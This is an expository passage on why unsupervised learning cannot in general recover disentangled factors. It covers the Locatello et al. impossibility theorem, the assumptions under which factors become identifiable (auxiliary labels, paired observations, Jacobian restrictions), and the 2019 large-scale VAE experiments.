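In Darmois's construction, one of the new variables is identical to an old one, so the mixing is only partial. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that every new variable can depend on every factor at once.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a random vector *z* with *d* > 1 components whose density is the product of the components' own densities, *p*(*z*) = ∏<sub>i</sub> *p*(*z*<sub>i</sub>). The components are the factors, and the product form means that they are independent. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions *f*, each taking the support of *z* (the set of values it can have) onto itself, such that

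$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u,$$

$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the support}.$$

The first condition is what Locatello and colleagues mean by "completely entangled". Changing any one factor slightly, while the others stay fixed, changes every coordinate of *f*(*z*). The second condition means that *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*.

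The proof constructs *f* in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, *F*<sub>i</sub>(*z*<sub>i</sub>), where *F*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) is the probability that the factor is at most *v*. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the number that has that percentile in a standard Gaussian. If Φ is the function that gives Gaussian percentiles, this step applies its inverse, Φ<sup>−1</sup>. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
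3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix *A* that has no zero entries. Such a matrix rotates the space and may also reflect it, so the results are again independent standard Gaussians, but each is now a mixture of all the factors.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, one coordinate at a time. This restores the original distribution of each factor.

In one line,

$$f(z) = F^{-1}\big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\big).$$

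Only the third step mixes coordinates. The others stretch or compress each coordinate separately, so by the chain rule the derivative of *f*<sub>i</sub> with respect to factor *j* is the matrix entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> times positive numbers. Since *A*<sub>ij</sub> isn't zero, the derivative isn't zero either.

Infinitely many suitable matrices exist. For any vector *v* of length 1, the matrix *I* − 2*vv*<sup>T</sup> is orthogonal. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 2*v*<sub>i</sub>² and its other entries are −2*v*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>, so none is zero unless some *v*<sub>i</sub>² equals 0 or ½. With two factors and *v* = (√0.1, √0.9), for example, the rows of the matrix are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). Changing *v* gives another matrix and so another *f*.

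### Two factors and a 45-degree rotation

Suppose the two factors are an object's size and its horizontal position, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first step changes nothing, and the second produces two Gaussian values, *a* and *b*. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (*a* − *b*)/√2 and (*a* + *b*)/√2, which the last step converts back to percentiles.

| Size and position | Gaussian values | After the rotation | New coordinates |
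|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.1, 0.5) | (−1.28, 0) | (−0.91, −0.91) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |

The first two rows differ only in size, yet both new coordinates fall from 0.82 to 0.18. A traversal of the new code would also mix size and position. Raising the first new coordinate from 0.18 to 0.82 while holding the second at 0.82 leads from the third row to the first, so the object's size increases from 0.5 to 0.9 and its position drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

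Rotating these uniform factors directly would have produced a diamond, revealing the rotation. Converting them to Gaussians first avoids this because the rotation then acts on a round cloud of points, and converting back spreads the points evenly over the square. The new coordinates are therefore uniform and independent, like size and position.

One model of the images samples a size and a position, and its decoder turns them into an image. A second model samples the two new coordinates, and its decoder applies the inverse of *f* before doing what the first decoder does. Given (0.82, 0.82), the second decoder recovers (0.9, 0.5) and draws the same large object in the middle. Both models sample their inputs uniformly from the same square, so every image has the same probability under both.

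A training method that receives only images cannot determine which model produced them, and no code can be disentangled with respect to both models. Suppose the method learns a code with one dimension for size and one for position. That code is disentangled if the first model is true but entangled if the second is, because each of its dimensions then depends on both of the real factors.

More unlabelled data would not help to distinguish the two models. Even infinitely many unlabelled images would determine only the distribution of images, which is the same under both models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with learning from labelled examples, where even simple methods approach the best possible answer as the number of examples grows.

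### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out any unsupervised method that recovers the factors for every possible generating process, but a particular method could still succeed on a particular dataset. The method in the example succeeds if the first model is true, and it might do so on every run. But nobody could confirm the success from the images alone, since they would look the same if the method had failed.

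The theorem allows a disentangled code to exist, since the true factors are one, but unlabelled data cannot distinguish it from the entangled alternatives. For many purposes this hardly matters, because *f* is invertible and the entangled code therefore contains the same information. A decoder or a sufficiently flexible classifier can work with either. The difference does matter to a person who reads one coordinate as "size", because a coordinate of an entangled code mixes several factors.

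The proof needs continuous factors, because only those have a density. The factors in dSprites take discrete values, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but discrete factors can have the same kind of ambiguity. For example, an object might be large half the time and, independently, on the left half the time. A code could record whether the object is large and whether the two factors agree, meaning both are true or both are false. These two entries are also independent and each true half the time, and together they determine both factors. But changing only the object's size changes both entries.

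### Objections

Theorem 1 assumes independent factors, whereas real ones are often correlated, and one might hope that the correlations would give the factors away. Locatello and colleagues said only that they expected a similar result to hold without independence. Khemakhem and colleagues give the argument. By the theorem of Hyvärinen and Pajunen, some function *g* turns the correlated factors into independent Gaussians. One can rotate those with an orthogonal matrix *M* and then undo *g*:

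$$z' = g^{-1}(M\,g(z)).$$

The mixed coordinates have exactly the same joint distribution as *z*, including any correlations. If large objects tend to be near the bottom of the picture, the two mixed coordinates will be correlated in the same way as size and vertical position. The argument works for any prior that is the same for all observations. It doesn't apply if the prior depends on something else the researcher observes about each example, such as a class label, so using such a prior is one way to restore a guarantee.

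Real generating processes aren't arbitrary. Objects and cameras obey physical laws, which presumably don't mix size and position before producing an image. Locatello and colleagues accept this and write that suitable biases might exploit such structure. Simon and colleagues present their own proof as a challenge to the impossibility claim. They prove that the factors are identifiable if, roughly, different factors change the observation in directions at right angles to one another and some further conditions hold. The two results are compatible because the impossibility claim is about all generating processes, while Simon and colleagues' proof covers only a restricted class. Anyone who relies on that proof still needs a reason to think that their data belongs to this class.

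The most serious objection concerns the decoder.

 

The entangled model seems to need a more complicated decoder, which has to undo the mixing before it can produce an image, so a network that prefers simple functions might settle on the original factors. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) make this intuition more precise in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. The construction of *f* uses the distributions of the factors, so the entangled decoder has to be tuned to them. If large objects became more common, size and position could remain independent, but the coordinates that the old *f* produces would not. Gresele and colleagues call such solutions "non-generic" because they depend on a coincidence between how the factors vary and how they produce the image.

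This works less well when the factors are Gaussian, as in the usual VAE prior. The mixing is then a rotation, and Khemakhem and colleagues point out that the decoder's first layer can cancel it. That layer typically multiplies the code by a weight matrix, so cancelling the rotation changes only the values of the weights, and the entangled decoder is no larger than the original.

Turning "no coincidences" into a usable criterion is also hard. Gresele and colleagues examined an existing criterion from research on telling causes from effects. Applied to this problem, it requires that the density of the factors be uncorrelated with the logarithm of how much the decoder stretches or compresses the space around each point. If the factors are uniform, their density is constant and the correlation is zero. Darmois's construction always yields uniform factors, so it passes this test however badly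 it mixes the true ones. Gresele and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition on the decoder, the same right-angle condition that Simon and colleagues later used.

Even a good measure of simplicity might not select the factors that people name. For a network that outputs red, green and blue pixel values, those amounts may be the easiest to store, even if people want a dimension for hue. A preference for simple decoders is itself an inductive bias, so anyone who relies on it accepts that the data alone is not enough.

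### Why both the method and the data need a bias

Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method needs one because *z* and *f*(*z*) fit the images equally well, so something other than fit has to determine which one the model learns.

A method's preference for one solution helps only if it matches how the data was generated. A machine that draws objects might have two dials that each change both size and position, as the new coordinates above do. Its images would have the same distribution as those from a machine with separate dials for size and position. A method that strongly prefers to separate size from position would return the same code for both machines, and for the first machine neither dimension would correspond to a dial. Strengthening the preference would make the method return that wrong answer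 more consistently.

The β-VAE shows how the method and the images have to fit together. In the account by Burgess and colleagues, the method gives each dimension its own precision, and the images make errors in position raise the reconstruction loss more than errors in size. That account doesn't explain why a β-VAE should separate horizontal from vertical position. A small shift raises the loss by about the same amount in either direction, so two diagonal axes would do equally well.

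Higgins and colleagues nevertheless found horizontal and vertical dimensions on dSprites, so something else must have favoured them. One candidate is that the positions in dSprites fill a square. In diagonal coordinates the square becomes a diamond, which makes the two coordinates dependent. The β-VAE penalises this dependence, unless the network also learns the extra stretching that makes the coordinates independent again. If the positions filled a circle instead, horizontal and vertical axes would have no such advantage over diagonal ones, and the same method could return either pair.

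## Assumptions under which the factors can be recovered

Guaranteeing that training recovers the factors requires an assumption about how the data arose that rules out every entangled alternative. Researchers have proposed many such assumptions. Most of their theorems use the same definition of recovery, which Gresele and colleagues state for a class of models.

A model here is a pair (*g*, *p*), where *p* is the distribution of the factors and *g* is the generating map, which turns factors into an observation. Suppose two models in the class, (*g*<sub>a</sub>, *p*<sub>a</sub>) and (*g*<sub>b</sub>, *p*<sub>b</sub>), produce the same distribution of observations. The map

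$$h = g_b^{-1}\circ g_a$$

takes the factors of an image under model *a* to its factors under model *b*. The class is identifiable if, for every such pair of models,

$$h(z) = P\big(h_1(z_1), \dots, h_d(z_d)\big),$$

where each *h*<sub>i</sub> is an invertible function of one factor and *P* only changes the order. The two models then have the same dimensions, possibly in a different order and each on its own scale. If the true model belongs to the class, any other model in the class that fits the data perfectly gives a disentangled code.

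*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) identifies exactly which maps *h* remain under a given set of assumptions. A map remains if and only if it equals *g*<sub>b</sub><sup>−1</sup> ∘ *g*<sub>a</sub> for two generating maps that the assumptions allow and turns one allowed distribution of the factors into another. One can therefore shrink the set of remaining maps by restricting the generating maps, the distributions, or both.

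In factor analysis, *h* has to be linear and preserve a standard Gaussian, which leaves only rotations and reflections. Rescaling doesn't qualify, because doubling a factor would raise its variance from the required 1 to 4. Linear ICA excludes rotations but allows rescaling, because it doesn't fix the factors' distributions. A VAE with a very flexible decoder hardly restricts *g*, so *h* can be any map that preserves the prior, including the entangled *f* of the previous section.

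Xi and Bloem-Reddy assume that different factor values always give different observations, and their framework excludes discrete observations in nearly all cases. Results of this kind don't strictly cover dSprites, because its squares look the same after a quarter turn and its pixels are either black or white.

### Labels, pairs and time

Khemakhem and colleagues proved a well-known guarantee for a model they called the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Each data point comes with an extra observed variable *u*, such as a class label or a time. The distribution of the factors depends on *u*, but the generating map does not. As Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain, the same *h* must then convert model *a*'s factor distribution into model *b*'s for every value of *u*, so each additional value can rule out more candidates for *h*.

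Suppose pictures of objects come from three warehouses. Size and position are independent Gaussians with mean 0, and their variances are (1, 1) in the first warehouse, (4, 1) in the second and (1, 4) in the third. With the first warehouse alone, any rotation of the two factors would fit equally well, because the rotated coordinates are also independent. In the second, a 45-degree rotation gives two coordinates with a covariance of 1.5, so they are not independent.

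Nonlinear mixtures fail too. Changing coordinates with *h* stretches space in the same way for every *u*, so the stretching cancels when one divides the density for one warehouse by the density for another:

$$\frac{p_a(z\,|\,u)}{p_a(z\,|\,u_0)} = \frac{p_b(h(z)\,|\,u)}{p_b(h(z)\,|\,u_0)}.$$

For Gaussians with mean 0, the logarithm of each side is a weighted sum of squared factors plus a constant. Comparing the second and third warehouses with the first gives two equations, whose solution is

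$$h_i(z)^2 = L_{i1}z_1^2 + L_{i2}z_2^2 + c_i.$$

The left side is never negative, so neither coefficient can be negative. Since *h* is smooth and invertible on the whole plane, *h*<sub>i</sub> must be zero along a curve. But if both coefficients were positive, the right side would be zero at one point at most. So each *h*<sub>i</sub> depends on a single factor, and *h* only reorders and rescales the factors.

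The iVAE theorem extends this to exponential families, distributions in which *u* enters the log density only through the weights on *K* fixed functions of the factors. Given *K* + 1 sufficiently different values of *u*, those functions can be recovered up to an invertible matrix and an offset. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this recovery follows from the form of the distributions alone, without assuming independent factors or a smooth decoder. Separating the individual factors requires further conditions, such as the smoothness used above.

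The guarantee fails if the variances always rise and fall together, say (1, 1) in one warehouse and (4, 4) in another, because a rotation of the factors then can't be detected in either. It also fails if the label shifts only the averages of Gaussian factors with equal variances, since one can rotate the averages along with the factors. In practice, the bigger problem is probably that *u* also changes the generating map. If two hospitals use different X-ray scanners, the hospital label affects both which patients appear and how a body produces an image, so the theorem no longer applies.

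A second view of the same example can also help recover the factors. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider an image with its caption, or clinical data with genomic data. If both views come from the same factors, assumptions that identify the factors from one view also identify them for the other.

In 2020 Locatello, Poole and colleagues studied pairs of observations that share only some of their factors. For example, someone photographs an object, changes either its size or its position, and photographs it again without recording which one changed. The learner then looks for a code in which exactly one coordinate changes within each pair. The entangled code from the previous section fails this requirement, because reducing the size from 0.9 to 0.1 lowered both coordinates from 0.82 to 0.18.

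A short argument excludes every other smooth mixture of size and position. When only size changes, one coordinate must stay constant. It must be the same coordinate everywhere, because if the two coordinates swapped roles, neither would respond to size at the point of the swap, and the code would lose information there. That coordinate therefore depends only on position. When only position changes, the other coordinate must stay constant, so it depends only on size.

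The learner needs to know how many factors changed but not which ones. It cannot separate factors that always change together. If size and brightness either both change or both stay the same in every pair of photographs, a mixture of the two changes in exactly the same pairs as they do, so the learner cannot use the pairs to rule out the mixture.

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that nonlinear ICA also becomes identifiable for suitable time series. Suppose size changes slowly in a video, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while position changes faster, with a correlation of 0.3. If both have variance 1, a 45-degree rotation gives two coordinates that are uncorrelated within a frame, but the first coordinate has a covariance of (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3 with the second coordinate one frame later. This reveals the mixing even if the factors are Gaussian. If both correlations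 were 0.6, the covariance would be zero and would not rule out the rotation. Ruling out nonlinear mixtures requires stronger conditions on how each factor changes over time.

### Limits on the generating map

Other guarantees need no extra information but restrict *g*. Most of these restrictions concern its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. Column *i*, written ∂*g*/∂*z*<sub>i</sub>, lists how fast each pixel changes as factor *i* increases.

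A white bar on a long black strip shows what these restrictions can and cannot do. Two numbers determine the picture. They could be the positions of the left and right ends, the centre and the width, or the left end and the width, which is how drawing software often stores a rectangle. In this example, the ends are slightly blurred, so the pixels change smoothly as the ends move, and the ends stay far enough apart that they never affect the same pixels.

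The strictest common assumption is that *g* is a local isometry, meaning that small steps of equal size change the observation by equal amounts, whatever their starting point or direction. The bar satisfies this when the factors are its two ends. If two models are both local isometries, *h* preserves distances, so it can only rotate, reflect and shift. The problem is then the same as in linear ICA, where independent factors are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. Apart from scale, the centre and the width are a 45-degree rotation of the two ends. Local isometry therefore does not distinguish between these two descriptions, but independence does if only one of the two pairs is independent.

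Ordinary pictures easily violate this assumption. Moving a white square sideways by one pixel changes 20 pixels if the square is 10 pixels wide and 40 if it is 20 wide, so the effect of position on the pixels depends on size.

Conformal maps can stretch by different amounts in different places, as long as the stretching at each place is the same in all directions. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that this is still enough with three or more factors, if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The proof relies mainly on a classical theorem by Liouville, which in three or more dimensions leaves only shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and inversions (which swap the inside and outside of a sphere) as candidates for *h*. In two dimensions conformal maps are much more varied,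 but Buchholz and colleagues prove a similar result for factors with bounded ranges.

Conformality is still a strong assumption because it requires the stretching to be the same in all directions. Images of an ellipse don't meet this requirement. Moving the ellipse changes many pixels whether it is nearly round or long and thin, but rotating it changes few pixels if it is nearly round and many if it is long and thin.

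Gresele and colleagues drop the requirement of equal stretching. Their independent mechanism analysis, or IMA, keeps only the right angles between the columns of the Jacobian, and measures violations by

$$c_{\text{IMA}} = \sum_i \log\left\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right\| - \log|\det J_g|.$$

This compares the volume of a box whose sides are as long as the columns with the volume that the columns actually span. It is zero when the columns meet at right angles and positive otherwise. For the bar, it is zero when the bar is described by its two ends or by its centre and width. It is 0.35 when the bar is described by its left end and width, because raising either number moves the right end to the right, and the two columns meet at 45 degrees.

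They motivate this with the cocktail party problem, where one person's position should not be fine-tuned to where another person stands or where the microphones are placed. They add that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, which gives some reason to expect right angles in images with thousands of pixels.

Gresele and colleagues prove that Darmois's percentile construction always violates the condition when the observed variables are dependent. They also prove that, if the true map is conformal, the rotation trick behind the impossibility theorem violates the condition except for special rotations. In a test with 1,000 random mixtures of two factors, every learned Darmois solution had a value clearly above zero. These results exclude the known counterexamples, but others may exist. Buchholz and colleagues prove only local identifiability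 for maps with perpendicular columns, which roughly means that one can't gradually deform the true solution into a mixed one without changing the data.

IMA cannot always decide between two descriptions of the same data. If a ball's position on a field follows a round Gaussian around the centre, then *x* and *y* are independent, and so are its distance from the centre and its angle. Both descriptions also have Jacobians with perpendicular columns.

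Some restrictions that sound equally reasonable do not help recover the factors. One example is requiring *g* to preserve volume. When the factors are uniform, the entangling map *f* also preserves volume, so an entangled generating map meets the requirement whenever the true one does. Buchholz and colleagues prove that the class of volume-preserving maps is not even locally identifiable.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, look mainly at which pixels each factor affects, rather than at angles. They define factors by their effects on observations, so the guarantees hold for almost any distribution of the factors, including strongly dependent ones. The simplest version assumes that no two factors affect the same pixel at the same time, and that no factor splits into smaller parts that affect separate pixels. A learned model whose dimensions also affect separate pixels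 must then recover the factors. If one true factor influenced two learned dimensions, those dimensions would split its effects into separate sets of pixels, which the second assumption rules out.

In this theory, a factor can have several dimensions, such as all the properties of one object, and the guarantee then doesn't cover the individual dimensions within it. An object made of two separate parts that move independently violates the second condition. A learned model could then combine one of the object's parts with a part of another object.

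A weaker version lets the sets of pixels affected by different factors overlap, as long as no set contains another. It extends earlier work on sparse dependence, in which each factor affects only some of the observed variables. It permits shadows and partly hidden objects, but not a light that brightens the whole picture, because the light affects every pixel that the other factors affect. The learned Jacobian must also have no more nonzero entries than the true one, and effects must not cancel by accident.

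For the bar, Matthes and colleagues' simplest condition selects the two ends as the factors, because changing the centre or the width affects the pixels at both ends. It does so even if centre and width are the independent pair, whereas IMA combined with independence would then favour centre and width. The same images can therefore fully satisfy the assumptions of both methods, yet the methods return different factors.

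### Right angles and every combination

Simon and colleagues want to drop the assumption that the factors are independent but still require the columns of *g*'s Jacobian to be perpendicular. They use a trivial example to show that this requirement alone is not enough to recover the factors. If *g* leaves its input unchanged, the columns are perpendicular and *g* can produce any distribution of data, so each observed variable would count as a factor. They therefore add two conditions.

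One concerns what they call the relative frame. At any image, the columns of the Jacobian, shortened or lengthened to length 1, give one direction in pixel space per factor. Two models of the same images give two such sets of directions, and an orthogonal matrix *R* converts one set into the other. *R* may vary from image to image. The condition says that if *R* stays constant, to every order, as each dimension varies alone, it must also stay constant when several vary together:

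$$\partial_i^k R(u)=0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and } k\ge 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \partial^\alpha R(u)=0 \;\text{ for all } |\alpha|\ge 1.$$

This assumption forbids, for example, a relative rotation by the angle *u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>. Starting from (0, 0), this angle stays zero when only one of the numbers varies, but not when both do. Simon and colleagues argue that such a rotation would be an effect of a group of factors but not of any single factor in it. This assumption is the hardest of theirs to judge, because it involves comparing the true model with every possible alternative.

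The other condition is that each factor has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. The possible codes then fill a cube (or its equivalent in *d* dimensions) once each dimension is rescaled separately. The factors may be correlated. For example, the condition holds if one binary factor being 0 makes another 0 with probability 0.9, because the second is still 1 in the remaining cases. It would fail if the second were always 0 whenever the first was.

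Together with smoothness conditions on *g*, these assumptions make the factors identifiable. The proof uses the corners of the cube.

1. Two models that fit the same data have a map *h* between their codes. Because both have perpendicular columns, the Jacobian of *h* is *R* with a diagonal matrix on either side.
2. After rescaling, *h* maps the cube onto itself and must take faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
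3. A small movement within a face has to stay within the corresponding face, which forces one column of *R* to point along an axis. An edge lies on *d* − 1 faces at once, which fixes the remaining column too. Along an edge, *R* therefore only reorders the axes and flips signs. It cannot jump from one order to another, so it is constant.
4. At a corner, edges leave in all *d* directions, so *R* doesn't change when any one dimension varies alone. By the relative-frame condition, it doesn't change when several vary together either. All its derivatives at the corner are zero, and for the very smooth (analytic) functions assumed here this makes *R* constant everywhere.

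So *h* reorders the dimensions and rescales each one separately. Simon and colleagues prove a second result for independent factors that allows unbounded ranges. Percentiles of independent factors always fill a cube, so nearly the same argument works. This argument can leave one fixed rotation, which is ruled out if at most one factor is Gaussian. If a factor has no upper or lower bound, the observation must also approach a limit as the factor becomes extreme.

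The requirement that every combination occurs is easy to violate. If the bar has to fit inside a strip of fixed length, a wide bar cannot have its centre near either edge. The possible pairs of centre and width therefore form a triangle, and rescaling the centre and width separately cannot turn it into a square. The possible positions of the two ends also form a triangle, since the left end has to stay left of the right one. dSprites avoids the problem because it was generated with every combination of its factors.

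Simon and colleagues tested the theory with normalising flows, invertible networks that can compute the exact probability of each observation. They generated data with 3, 6 or 9 factors, independent or dependent, using either conformal maps or more general maps whose Jacobians have perpendicular columns. For each setting they trained 30 flows with Gresele and colleagues' penalty and 30 without. All 720 flows fitted the data about equally well. The averages for six independent factors were as follows.

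| Score | Flow without penalty | Flow with penalty | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| MIG | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The flows trained without the penalty kept nearly all the information about the factors but mixed the factors thoroughly. Results were similar when the factors were dependent, which supports the claim that independence isn't essential. The penalty enforces only the right angles, and nothing else in training enforced the relative-frame condition, so either the rival solutions that this condition excludes are rare or training seldom finds them.

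These experiments show that the penalty works when the data meets the assumptions, as Simon and colleagues ensured it did. For example, they usually drew a quarter of the dependent data uniformly from the cube so that every combination occurred. Correlation scores fell with nine factors, and the team attributes most failures to learned codes that folded over on themselves. An extra penalty at the boundary helped, but it requires some knowledge of the factors' range. The method also computes the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. When the possible values fill a known shape other than a cube, symmetry can leave several answers; a crescent, for instance, gave two.

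### What remains of the impossibility result

Simon and colleagues' proof doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, since its conditions are an inductive bias of the kind that Locatello and colleagues called for. But it does give a reason to doubt the pessimism that many people took from the theorem. If most real data had perpendicular columns and included every combination, unlabelled data would usually be enough to recover the factors.

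Nobody has shown that the true factors behind photographs act at right angles. Simon and colleagues mention that other researchers have used a similar penalty to disentangle image generators, which is encouraging but isn't proof. They also treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of "concept" rather than as something to verify in a dataset. That definition protects the theorem from counterexamples, but it leaves open whether these "concepts" are the ones people name.

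The bar example suggests that they often won't be. Left end and width describe the bar well, but they fail the definition. The definition also depends on the camera. Suppose the sensor is twice as sensitive on its right half, and the bar extends across the middle. The columns for centre and width then meet at 53 degrees instead of 90, so centre and width no longer qualify as concepts, although the bar is the same. The two ends still qualify. A change of sensor gives a person no reason to stop thinking of the bar as having a centre and a width.

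One can reasonably reply that any definition has to set a boundary somewhere and this one at least permits a proof. That makes it a useful criterion for designing a model, but weaker support for trusting a dimension's name unless someone has separately checked that the named concept meets the criterion.

### How much data a guarantee needs

Identifiability is about unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, asks how many examples are enough when each comes with an extra variable *u*. The answer, up to a constant, is

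$$n \approx \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\Delta},$$

where *d* is the number of factors, *ε* is the error (1 minus the mean correlation coefficient) and *δ* is the accepted probability of failure. Δ measures how much *u* matters. It is the smallest KL divergence between the factor distributions for any two values of *u*. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples, and doubling Δ halves the number. Lyu and Fu had given a finite-sample guarantee in 2022, and Jiang adds a lower bound that matches the upper one. The analysis assumes that the factors are identifiable and that training finds the best encoder, or at least that gradient descent reliably approaches it.

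A researcher cannot determine from Δ alone whether the first of these assumptions holds. For the two warehouses with variances (1, 1) and (4, 4), Δ is 0.64 nats, yet a researcher could not detect a rotation of the factors from any number of pictures.

Jiang's experiments give little support to the predicted effect of more data. Going from 500 to 10,000 examples should have cut the error by a factor of about 4.5, but in the best of nine training set-ups, the fitted trend amounts to a reduction of less than half a percent. Jiang blames the training procedure. Starting the encoder near the true solution helped, but the error still fell only from 0.58 to 0.51. The paper also recommends about 500 examples per factor, divided by Δ, for an error of 0.10. With ten factors and Δ = 1, that means 5,000 examples, but another experiment in the paper used those values and had errors between 0.53 and 0.65.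 The formula may well describe ideal training, but planning a dataset around the recommended number would be unwise.

### Dimensions without names

Even if all the assumptions hold and the data is unlimited, two laboratories that train the same identifiable model on the same images may get dimensions that differ in order, sign and scale. The laboratories can agree on which images share a value of a factor, and on whether two factors are independent. But Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that they will generally disagree about the effect of adding a fixed amount to a dimension, as in a traversal. An alarm set to go off at 1.5 in one laboratory would also mean something different in the other.

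Xi and Bloem-Reddy show how to remove even these differences. If researchers fix the factor distributions for enough values of *u* before they fit the decoder, and these meet some technical conditions, every image gets a unique code. Different laboratories then get the same numbers because they use the same convention, which they have to publish with the model.

Neither kind of guarantee provides names for the dimensions. A person still has to look at what each dimension does or compare it with labels. For example, if a dataset shows one object at various distances from the camera, an identifiable model could recover distance perfectly, up to scale. But the object looks smaller whenever it is further away, so a person who makes a traversal could just as easily call the dimension "size". Both names fit all the training images, but one of them would be wrong for a close-up photograph of a toy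 version of the object.

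## How often training separates the factors in practice

The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee, but training might still separate the factors most of the time. Testing this requires datasets with known factors and many training runs, since a single good run could be luck.

### The 2019 experiment

Locatello and colleagues reported such an experiment in 2019, in the same paper as their theorem. They trained six methods at six regularisation strengths each, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. They estimated that repeating the work would take one graphics processor about two and a half years.

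All six methods are VAEs with a changed or added penalty, and the regularisation strength is the weight on that penalty (β in the β-VAE). Two are the β-VAE and the version by Burgess and colleagues in which the code's capacity rises during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation, which is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes and the distribution they would have if the dimensions were independent. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between dimensions through the covariance matrix.

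Locatello and colleagues trained models on dSprites, three variants of it (with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape) and three image sets of 3D objects (Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D). Every model had ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture. They fixed the regularization strengths in advance and used the factor labels only for scoring.

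No method was best throughout. On Cars3D, for example, the methods' scores overlapped heavily, and a lucky seed at a poor strength often beat an unlucky seed at a good one. Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method predicted 37% of the variation in scores on average, and that method and strength together predicted 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a researcher has no reason to choose one seed over another.

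Locatello and colleagues concluded that random seeds and regularization strengths seem to matter more than the method. That is true of the two combined, but by these figures the method accounts for more than the strength, which adds only 22 percentage points. They also acknowledge that a different range of strengths could have favoured some methods. They reached the same conclusions in a larger study published in 2020.

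The seed would matter less if researchers could identify the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested four quantities for this purpose: the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full VAE objective and an estimate of the total correlation. None consistently tracked the disentanglement scores.

They also tested whether good settings transfer. In each trial they took a random seed, found the method and strength with the highest score on a labelled dataset, applied that setting with a new seed, and compared the result with a model picked at random. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the transferred setting did at least as well.

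| | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Another score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Picking both models at random would give at least 50%. Someone with unlabelled data has to borrow settings from another dataset, so only the right-hand column applies to them, and its results are not much better than chance. Even with labels for the same dataset, the chosen setting did worse than a random model about one time in five.

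Locatello and colleagues compared a classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with faster learning, so usefulness may be a poor way to recognise a good code. They advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

### Sampled codes and mean codes

During training, a VAE decodes random samples from the encoder's bell curves, but after training, people usually use the curves' means as the code. Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both. As the regularisation strength rose, the dimensions of the sampled codes generally became less correlated, as intended, but those of the mean codes became more correlated for every method except DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts on the means directly.

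Noise can produce this pattern. Suppose two dimensions each have a total variance of 1, matching the prior. Under a weak penalty, the means might account for 0.95 of that variance and independent noise for the other 0.05. If the means have a correlation of 0.3, the samples have a correlation of 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29. Under a strong penalty, the means might account for only 0.2 of the variance. The means' correlation could then rise to 0.8 while the samples' correlation fell to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

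Size and position are independent in dSprites, so accurate dimensions for them would be uncorrelated. But a model can satisfy its penalty quite well during training and still produce means that rise and fall together, which would mislead anyone reading them off an interface as "size" and "position".

### Why some runs succeed

More training runs separate the factors well than chance would explain. On dSprites, a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a penalty, averaged 0.09 on a variant of MIG, while a β-VAE averaged 0.33. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) reports these figures and traces the difference to the encoder's noise. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that the separate σ for each dimension was responsible.

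Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns two numbers, *x* and *y*, into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x+y,\; -3x+y,\; 5x-y).$$

The encoder adds independent noise to *x* and *y*, with standard deviations σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub>. The noise causes an average squared error of

$$(4^2+3^2+5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2+1^2+1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2.$$

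Less noise would reduce this error but raise the KL penalty. When both dimensions are precise, the noise affects the penalty only through the product σ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub>. For a fixed product *P*, the error is lowest, at 24.5*P*, when 50σ<sub>x</sub>² = 3σ<sub>y</sub>², which makes *x* much more precise than *y*.

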